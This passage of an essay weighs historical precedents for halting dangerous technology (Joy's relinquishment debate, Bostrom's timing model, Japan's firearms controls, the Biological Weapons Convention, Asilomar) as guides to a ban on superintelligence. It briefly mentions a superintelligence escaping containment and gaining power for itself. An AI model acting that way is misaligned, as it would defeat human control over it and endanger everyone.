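Joy wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought he had missed the brakes because he looked only at technology. They gave nuclear power as their example in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). Enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a reactor in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties then drastically slowed the industry. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they added that experts in 1974 had still expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were actually around 100.

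Brown and Duguid's more recent example was genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s the companies selling them seemed unstoppable, but within a few years they faced boycotts, lawsuits and new regulations on several continents. Brown and Duguid expected warnings such as Joy's to provoke similar resistance, and called them self-unfulfilling prophecies because people who hear them act to prevent the predicted outcome.

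This argument answers Joy's despair better than it answers his proposal. The protesters who stopped nuclear plants did so deliberately, and anyone campaigning against superintelligence could claim to be trying to do the same. Brown and Duguid mainly objected to his reliance on individual scientists refusing to do the work. They wanted new institutions, and pointed to the many that Americans had founded in the early twentieth century to cope with industrial change.

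Neighbours can object to a nuclear plant and shoppers can refuse to buy a modified tomato, but an AI system that a company uses mainly to build the next one has no customers who could object. Public pressure also stops good things as readily as bad ones. Kurzweil complained that activists had delayed golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, by at least five years. Joy himself had thought golden rice was probably a good thing.

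Brown and Duguid also warned against exaggeration. The economist Thomas Malthus wrongly predicted that population would outrun food, and his forecast helped to justify harsh treatment of the English poor. They wrote that people who overestimate a new threat may come to see civil liberties as a luxury. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to ask for the lightest enforcement that would work.

### The people who die waiting

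More's ethical objection was that Joy had counted the risks of developing the technologies but hardly any of the harm from giving them up. He compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a person should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. In his reply, published by Extropy Institute, More argued that relinquishment would require a large sacrifice, because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time.

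Joy acknowledged that the technologies might cure most diseases and extend life, but he argued that people should not pursue near-immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. He suggested looking for happiness elsewhere, such as in altruism. Max More would have rejected this even if Joy's forecasts were right, so evidence about technology could not settle that part of their disagreement. He wrote that better odds of survival would not make relinquishment the most ethical choice for someone who values the search for knowledge and progress.

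Bostrom has since quantified the harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death close to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

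The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. At Bostrom's medium discount rate, under which each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the threshold falls to 44 per cent. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it rises to about 72 per cent.

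The model also measures only an average. In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people would still raise average life expectancy, because the four survivors would have a total of 5,600 years left to live, compared with 4,000 for all 100 people without the launch. Hardly anyone would call that a success. Bostrom does not either, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

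Most supporters of a moratorium do not want to choose between now and never, and Bostrom next asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. In his model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, while research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. The table shows the best waiting times his formula gives, without discounting.

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
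|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Under the model, when research is very slow, it is best to launch at once even at a 50 per cent risk of killing everybody, because waiting barely lowers the risk. When research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year would then lower it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes in that year, and a launch would have had a four-in-five chance of saving them, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

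These waits are short largely because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations also count, extinction is a much greater loss than a century's delay, which uses up only one century of what might be a very long future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In the opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left this perspective for later work that might never get done.

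The harm done by delay also depends on what else a ban forbids. Bostrom notes that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people expected ageing to slow by 90 per cent within five years without it. A law that left specialised medical AI legal could therefore answer part of More's objection, but only if such systems worked well enough. Joy's broader proposal might have restricted genetic engineering as well, and would have led to many more deaths.

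Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until a superintelligence is ready and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before its full release. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers have the actual system to test. This approach is nearly the opposite of Joy's advice to stop before acquiring the knowledge. It also requires that people can hold a finished superintelligence safely while they study it, and Vinge thought such a machine would get out.

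In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young people do, provided they agree about the risk. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison as a general case for speed and forget the assumptions behind it.

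### Joy's forecasts and his later views

Joy's forecasts about nanotechnology failed. He expected circuits made of single molecules to become enormously profitable by 2010 and thought a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely by 2020. Neither has happened, and there has been no gray goo disaster.

Joy's prediction about computing was more accurate. He said that by 2030 manufacturers would be making machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A single AI chip already does roughly a million times as many simple calculations a second as one of those computers, though it uses silicon rather than the molecular circuits he had in mind. He also thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. Software has come much closer to that than robot bodies have, and no robot can yet build a copy of itself from raw materials.

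The critics who doubted machine intelligence predicted less well than Joy. Brown and Duguid wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense and command of language. The Register speculated that a machine might never exceed the intelligence of its inventor. Max More thought that AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that faster chips would mean smarter machines. Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) that machines were already getting smarter. Kurzweil was right, and the systems that now prove famous theorems learned to do so. The objections about enforcement and the harm from delay have held up much better than these doubts about machine intelligence.

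Joy later became less gloomy. He left Sun in 2003 and joined the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) describes a later talk in which Joy discussed technologies that inspired him as well as those that worried him. Danaylov summed up the new message as proceeding with caution, because people can steer the future but not pick it.

Joy continued to believe that some knowledge is too dangerous to spread. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote in the New York Times that the American government had been foolish to publish the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. They wanted international agreements to limit such publications. Their proposal was narrow, like the relinquishment Kurzweil had proposed, but it restricted knowledge itself, as Joy had wanted.

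## Japan's retreat from firearms and how common such restraint is

Joy wanted to stop dangerous knowledge before it spread. Many people believe that Japan gave up the gun in the seventeenth century, which should have been harder because thousands of people already made and used guns. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Kirkus Reviews that year called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin offered it as proof that people can control technology, and it still appears in lists of precedents for restraining AI.

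### Perrin's account

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. The island's lord bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to MLIT, Japan's ministry of land and transport. The country was in the middle of a civil war, and gun-making spread quickly. According to *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's (1979) review of Perrin's book, one army could bring 10,000 gunmen to a battle by 1575, and Japan landed 40,000 in Korea about 20 years later. Perrin thought Japan probably had more and better guns than any European country, except for artillery.

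The samurai, Japan's warrior class, had reason to dislike firearms. They had spent years mastering the sword, and a peasant with a little training could now shoot them. In 1600 Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil wars, and his family's government, the shogunate, ruled until the 1860s.

The 2021 blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* describes how the shogunate cut the supply of guns. In 1607 it ordered gunsmiths and powder makers to move to the town of Nagahama and to clear every order with the central government. The Commissioner of Guns approved hardly any orders except the shogun's. The shogun also paid the smiths when they had nothing to make, which gave them a reason to comply. Many went back to making swords. By 1673 the shogun's standing order was for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. At that rate the smiths would have needed about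 52 years to equip the 10,000 gunmen of 1575.

By the middle of the nineteenth century the shogunate knew its weapons were out of date, but it had little money and few gunsmiths left. It urged the lords it had once disarmed to make their own guns. When an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw they could not defend the country with medieval weapons, and they eventually ordered a general rearmament. The government that replaced the shogunate took thousands of old matchlocks out of storage and fitted them with modern firing mechanisms.

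### What the historians found

Japanese historians have disputed this story since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, brings their evidence together in English and shows that villagers kept many guns. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, a territory that a lord governed under the shogun, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200.

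Even some villagers who had rebelled got their guns back. After about 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in 1637, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the survivors in his territory. The shogunate then removed him for failing to prevent the rising, and his successor returned the guns in 1639.

Villagers needed guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. Each gun nominally belonged to the domain, which kept a register, but in practice the village decided who could use it. In one village, a man's neighbours thought him selfish, so the village refused to let him keep his gun for another year and gave it to someone they trusted. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns in quarrels over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither side would shoot the other. Protesters who brought guns to an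 uprising generally fired them only as signals.

Japan regulated firearms but did not ban them, and warriors were among those who kept their guns. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became farm tools for some owners and ceremonial objects for others.

Historians disagree more about why Japan stopped making guns for war. *Putting the genie back in the barrel* quotes several of them. Peter Lorge writes that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman writes that "guns went out of style because war ended". Alexander Astroth defends part of Perrin's case and argues that the shogunate deliberately shut down the industry and kept the lords from buying guns at home or abroad.

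The timing partly supports Astroth. Gunsmiths in the port of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, long after the civil wars, so peace alone had not ended demand. Production fell most sharply after the shogunate tightened licensing around the capital in 1657 and across the country in the 1680s. But by then many of the buyers were farmers. Peace probably removed most of the demand for guns as weapons, and licensing then reduced the demand for guns as tools. The two causes are hard to separate, because lords who could not easily rearm were less able to start another war.

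Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun law to the Allied occupation after 1945, which wanted to disarm a defeated population. Some writers instead credit a lasting Japanese belief that guns are dishonourable, but Enomoto finds no such tradition.

### Which of Japan's conditions hold for AI

Even on the historians' account, Japan went two centuries with very little fighting, and its gun-making fell far behind Europe's. Watt doubted from the start that this proved Perrin's general claim, because Japan was feudal, closed to outsiders and at peace. Each of these conditions made the rule easier to keep, and most don't hold for AI.

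The shogun could give orders to every lord in Japan, and he held members of their families hostage. Nobody has such power over every government and company that might build a superintelligence. An earlier post in the same series, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, concludes that the shogun's method would not work today without a single world state. A treaty could replace some of that authority, but its members would have to agree to inspections like those the shogun imposed.

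Japan's isolation protected the policy for more than 200 years, since no foreign army with better guns was trying to invade. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be even better protected, because no country would be outside it. But if one country capable of building superintelligence stayed out of the ban, it would have the kind of advantage over the others that Perry's fleet had over Japan.

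The lords also had no war to prepare for, so they lost little by keeping old guns. But AI companies and governments are already competing in the way Vinge described.

The samurai gained from the limits on firearms and were also in charge. The nearest equivalent today might be lawyers or programmers who spent years learning skills that a machine could make worthless. They can vote and lobby, but they do not run the AI companies or the army. A company with a large lead in AI might also gain from a freeze.

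The shogunate could watch much of the gun industry because it had gathered so many smiths in one place. The supply for AI is similarly narrow, since only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. Some cheating still occurred in Japan. According to MLIT, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn from the gunsmiths at Kunitomo, then set up a hidden gun works that produced weapons until the nineteenth century. The peace survived because the extra matchlocks did not enable Sendai to conquer the country. A secret superintelligence might give its owner, or itself, a much larger advantage.

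### Looking for other cases

One unusual case is weak evidence of how often people hold back from a technology they want. AI Impacts, the project where Katja Grace works, has looked for more cases through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then investigate promising ones.

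In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. One is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Another is nuclear power, which some countries have banned or made very expensive. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building plants about tenfold.

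The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Estimates of the lives that earlier trials could have saved are rough. Korzekwa wrote of many thousands, while AI Impacts' list of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives a range of 100,000 to a million.

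Korzekwa concluded that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics might lose its standing with doctors altogether, which would be much worse than a fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Limits on use can also slow a technology's development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction and engineers had fewer chances to learn.

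Scientists have the most influence over a field while it is small, but the geoengineering case suggests that a norm among them can collapse quickly. Researchers first proposed geoengineering in 1974 and largely avoided it until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI research is already a huge field, and many people have built careers in it, so a taboo would be harder to establish now.

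Korzekwa's biggest doubt was whether anyone in these cases had really been tempted. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. Similarly, nuclear power's cleaner air mostly benefits people who do not own the plants. AI companies can charge for what their systems do, so they probably face a stronger temptation than the companies in these cases.

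Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has searched more widely for cases of such restraint. He described this work in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), and in an online comment he put his list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation. They include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

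Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that governments planned but never built. Abandoned projects leave few records, and some may still be secret. When a government does give up a weapon, later writers may assume that it would never have worked. This is a fair warning against pessimism, but Maas does not claim that AI would be easy to stop. Many of the technologies that a single country gave up needed long development with no profitable product along the way, and often one institution controlled the work, but both conditions are less true of AI.

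Neither project can show how common restraint is, because both searched for cases of it and did not count the technologies that people went on to build. A total of 160 cases would be 80 per cent of 200 tempting technologies, but only 0.8 per cent of 20,000. Maas's list also includes what he calls a 250-year firearms ban in Japan, which historians dispute, so some of the other entries may also prove weaker when examined closely.

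### What counts as restraint

A case counts as restraint only if somebody wanted the technology because they expected to gain from it, and could have built it or at least made a serious attempt. They must have stopped because of a law, a norm or a fear of harm, when expense and difficulty alone would not have stopped them. They must also have actually stopped, unlike the Soviet Union, which publicly renounced biological weapons but continued its program in secret.

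This test is slightly broader than the one AI Impacts uses. It also counts people who stop mainly to protect themselves, because some builders of superintelligence might stop for that reason.

The table applies the broader test to some of the cases.

| Case | Was someone able and tempted? | Why did they hold back? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle for weaving, before 1733 | No, apparently nobody had thought of it | Nobody made a decision | No |
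| Mechanised sawmills in England | Yes, inventors and investors | They wrongly believed Parliament had banned them | Yes, although the ban was imaginary |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Yes, but the aircraft might not have been worth the money | Cost and fear of accidents | Partly |
| Covid challenge trials | Yes, but the extra profit was uncertain | Medical ethics and review boards | Probably |
| Geoengineering | Yes, though warming is not yet very costly | Opposition from scientists and activists | Probably, for research |
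| Guns in Japan | Yes, some of the lords | Peace and the shogun's controls | Partly |

The sawmills are a surprisingly good case, because the delay lasted for centuries and a rumour of a law was enough to deter investors. Japan meets the test only for lords who wanted more guns and could not get them. The shogun gave up little, since he kept his guns and became safer when his rivals had fewer. His success is evidence that a strong authority can enforce limits on weapons, but much weaker evidence that a society will voluntarily give up a useful one.

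Nuclear weapons come closer to giving a rate, because one can count the governments that tried or considered building them and see how many gave up. Maas counts between 31 and 38 such programmes and reports that governments abandoned most of them. Some of those governments were protected or pressured by a powerful ally, so not all of them would pass the test. Even so, nine countries have the bomb today, about a quarter of the total. If would-be builders of superintelligence gave up at the same rate, about five in every 20 would carry on. Korzekwa pointed out that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. A rule that worked as well as those on nuclear power would therefore still not be good enough.

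## The ban on biological weapons

Joy called the American decision to abandon biological weapons a "shining example" of relinquishment. The decision led within three years to the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty had 190 member states by the end of 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was already violating its terms when it signed.

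### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

The United States ended its biological weapons programme even though the programme had not failed. By 1969 the armed forces had approved seven agents, and plants such as Pine Bluff in Arkansas could produce 650 tons a month to fill weapons, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced, without waiting for any other government to agree, that the country would stop this work, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, such as on vaccines.

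Nixon's advisers doubted that germs were much use in war. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, sunlight can kill them, and wind can carry them back to the attacker. Nixon could also deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and he told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them in response to one.

The other reason, which Joy emphasised, was that germ weapons are easy to copy. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile Third World countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a massive scale.

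The United States had reason to fear copies of its biological weapons even if it had little use for them, because a weapon that is nearly useless on a battlefield can still kill a great many people in a city. Germs added little to the power of the United States, which could already destroy cities, but they might add a lot to the power of a country without nuclear weapons.

Nixon was also under pressure over Vietnam, where American forces were using tear gas and the defoliant Agent Orange. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the chemical and biological treaties, notes that he ended the use of defoliants there in 1970 but let the army keep using tear gas, with restrictions. He was more willing to give up biological weapons, which the army was not using.

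### A test of purpose

Until then, diplomats had always negotiated about biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed this at first but changed its position in 1971. Governments signed the Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

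The Convention forbids members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. It does not list specific germs. It also forbids making weapons or equipment for spreading germs or toxins in war. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, forbids using them.

Under this test, a laboratory may grow a little anthrax to try out a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify keeping tons of the same strain for peaceful purposes. The wording also covers germs that nobody had engineered in 1972, which a list of banned germs would have missed. But the test is hard to enforce, because an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer has to work out what the owner wants it for. The amount is only a rough guide to intent, since a factory can grow tons from a single vial.

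The Convention leaves complaints to its members. They undertake to consult one another about any problem, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. A member that suspects a breach can also ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and the others must cooperate if the Council does. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation, including one into their own conduct.

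The first serious case came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Nobody took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No treaty member made a formal complaint to the Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and only Russia and China voted to investigate.

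The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate reports that someone has used biological weapons, but not reports that someone is making them. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of this arrangement, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

### The Soviet programme

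The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Some time between 1969 and 1971, while diplomats were discussing the treaty, its leaders decided on a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. His account relies mostly on scientists who worked in the programme, because the official documents are still secret.

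Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and do civilian biotechnology, was at the centre of the Soviet programme. Davis, who had studied the programme for British intelligence, estimated that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and that civilian work made up little more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. Another 15,000 or so people worked at military laboratories. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent, and according to Davis, the Soviet Union had missile warheads filled with plague before 1985.

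One reason for the expansion was that scientists needed money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted to rebuild the country's biology after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. He reportedly said that nobody in the party's Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him and his co-author that Ovchinnikov cared more about funding and influence than about weapons.

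Soviet officials also did not believe that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The security service told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. According to a later version of the story, the work had moved to universities and private companies, a claim that tours of old army laboratories could not disprove.

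The American government had made matters worse in the late 1960s with a secret deception campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden germ weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, quotes their description of the campaign as "a horrendous mistake".

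Because their biological weapons work was about to become illegal, Soviet officials classified it more highly than their nuclear weapons. This hid it from foreign governments and from people at home who might have objected. Some officers already thought that germs were ineffective and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, but only a few members of the General Staff knew about the plans, so fewer sceptics could argue against them.

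The secret began to come out in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior manager there, defected to the United States in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that nobody outside knew the full size of the programme before these defections. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the Convention and ordered it to stop, though Russian officials have since gone back to calling it defensive. Foreign experts have never managed to visit the main military laboratories.

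A programme with tens of thousands of staff had therefore stayed mostly hidden for about 17 years. Western governments had made this easier by closing intelligence desks after 1969. Davis recalls a senior British official calling the threat "nebulous" even after the Sverdlovsk accident. Joy hoped that scientists would report violations. Two eventually did, but both had to leave their country to do it, and an AI researcher in a closed state might face the same choice.

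Russia faced little punishment for the violation. Britain and the United States mostly raised it in private, and Western governments later paid to convert some of the laboratories to civilian work. They had good reason, because unemployed weapons scientists might have sold their skills elsewhere. Still, the episode gave other governments little reason to expect a heavy penalty for cheating.

### Trying to add inspectors

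Iraq had also built germ weapons. It signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. By Davis's figures, it had made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,000 litres of anthrax spores, partly with equipment from civilian vaccine plants, and had 25 missiles ready to carry germs or toxins.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider powers in Iraq than any ordinary treaty would give them. They still missed its biological weapons programme at first, and Iraq denied having made such weapons until 1995. The inspectors then had Iraq's main biological weapons factory demolished, but they remained convinced that it was hiding more and could not confirm that the programme was over. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

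Members of the Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in the 1990s. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits. It would also have created an organisation to investigate suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose defence research and companies' trade secrets.

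They had a point about cheats, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters. But visits might have made a programme as large as Biopreparat much harder to run, because thousands of people would have had to keep up the pretence in front of foreign experts. The group worked by consensus, so other governments could not go ahead without the Americans. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a CBW Events report by the observer Richard Guthrie, records that several delegates wanted to continue.

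Members did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025. The annual meeting of members that month opened and closed on the same day because of Russian procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The United States used the occasion to promote a plan to use AI to help verify compliance with the treaty, but had not settled many of the details.

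By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all of the part on compliance. But much of that part concerns what later talks on verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Even that was delicate, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the American delegation had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" earlier in the session. Members also disagreed about when a government may refuse to export biological materials and equipment, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

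The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in a video message that the Convention still offers no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that he asked delegates to agree on the report that week so that a conference in 2027 could adopt it.

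### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which has about 500 staff. They visit ordinary chemical plants and watch governments destroy their chemical weapons. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

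The known violations involved weapons that governments had not declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stock, almost 40,000 tonnes. About five months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement.

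A member can demand a surprise inspection of any site where it suspects cheating, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors were very good at checking what governments showed them but much less good at finding anything hidden, and the amount hidden in the Salisbury case would have fitted in a perfume bottle.

### Why most governments stayed out

Few governments have built biological weapons since 1972, and none has used them openly in war. In CBW Events' reports, Guthrie gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit and argues that its lack of inspectors has hidden its success. A sceptic would reply that governments gave up weapons they hardly wanted.

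Davis disputes the sceptic's premise, arguing that Nixon's announcement left the false impression that the weapons did not work. He says this encouraged "nuclear blindness", a belief that only the size of the explosion matters. The American trials support his claim that the weapons could kill. But a government may have no use for a weapon it believes would kill millions, particularly if it has nuclear weapons or fears someone who does. Iraq had germ weapons ready in 1991 but did not fire them, probably because it feared retaliation.

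The taboo is also older than the treaty. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs against an enemy that used them first. Zilinskas writes that the civilian leaders were appalled, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. But they did not close the laboratories. The taboo influenced what they admitted more than what they built, and the Convention seems to have affected their successors in much the same way.

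The two explanations are compatible if most governments would gain little from cheating. A government that expects little from germ weapons will obey the ban just to protect its reputation. The Soviet leadership and Iraq expected more, and the same taboo did not stop them. Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons, which had far better enforcement, because gas was useful against rebels who could not retaliate with it. On this evidence, the low value of germ weapons was the main reason governments complied, and the law and the taboo were enough to deter those that were only mildly interested.

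### How far the precedent fits AI

Biology and AI are alike in ways that make a ban harder to enforce. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and a data centre can run a search for new drugs or train a forbidden system. Germs and trained AI systems are also easy to copy.

The Convention's test of purpose would not work well for superintelligence. It works for germs because the main danger is a government that intends to use them as weapons. But a company could build a superintelligence to cure cancer and still lose control of it. A treaty that allowed any system with a peaceful purpose would allow nearly everything companies are now trying to build.

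The largest difference between biological weapons and AI is money. Biological weapons had no civilian market, so no industry lost a product when Nixon gave them up in 1969, and the United States could easily do without them. AI companies, by contrast, already sell their most capable systems to the public and expect to earn more from better ones. Governments also expect military and economic advantages from these systems. A ban would therefore require the leader in AI to give up what it values most.

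American drug companies had no wish to make biological weapons and lost nothing from the ban, but their trade association still opposed routine visits by inspectors because it feared for the companies' trade secrets. AI companies would have trade secrets to protect too, and a ban on smarter-than-human AI would also stop them from building the product they hope to sell.

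## Limits on genetic research, from Asilomar to mirror life

Biologists have several times tried to limit their own research before any law required it. They paused some DNA experiments in 1974, and many have since opposed cloning people, editing the genes of future babies and building mirror life (cells made from mirror-image molecules). Joy wanted scientists to restrain themselves in roughly this way. At first, only colleagues' disapproval enforces such a norm, so its effect depends largely on whether funders and governments adopt it.

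### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the summer of 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, quotes Berg recalling that about eighty people stayed up until midnight, drinking beer and discussing the possible hazards. Bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and spread disease. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that most of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

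On 26 July 1974, in a letter in *Science*, Berg and several colleagues asked researchers to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently shown how to clone genes in bacteria, also signed the letter.

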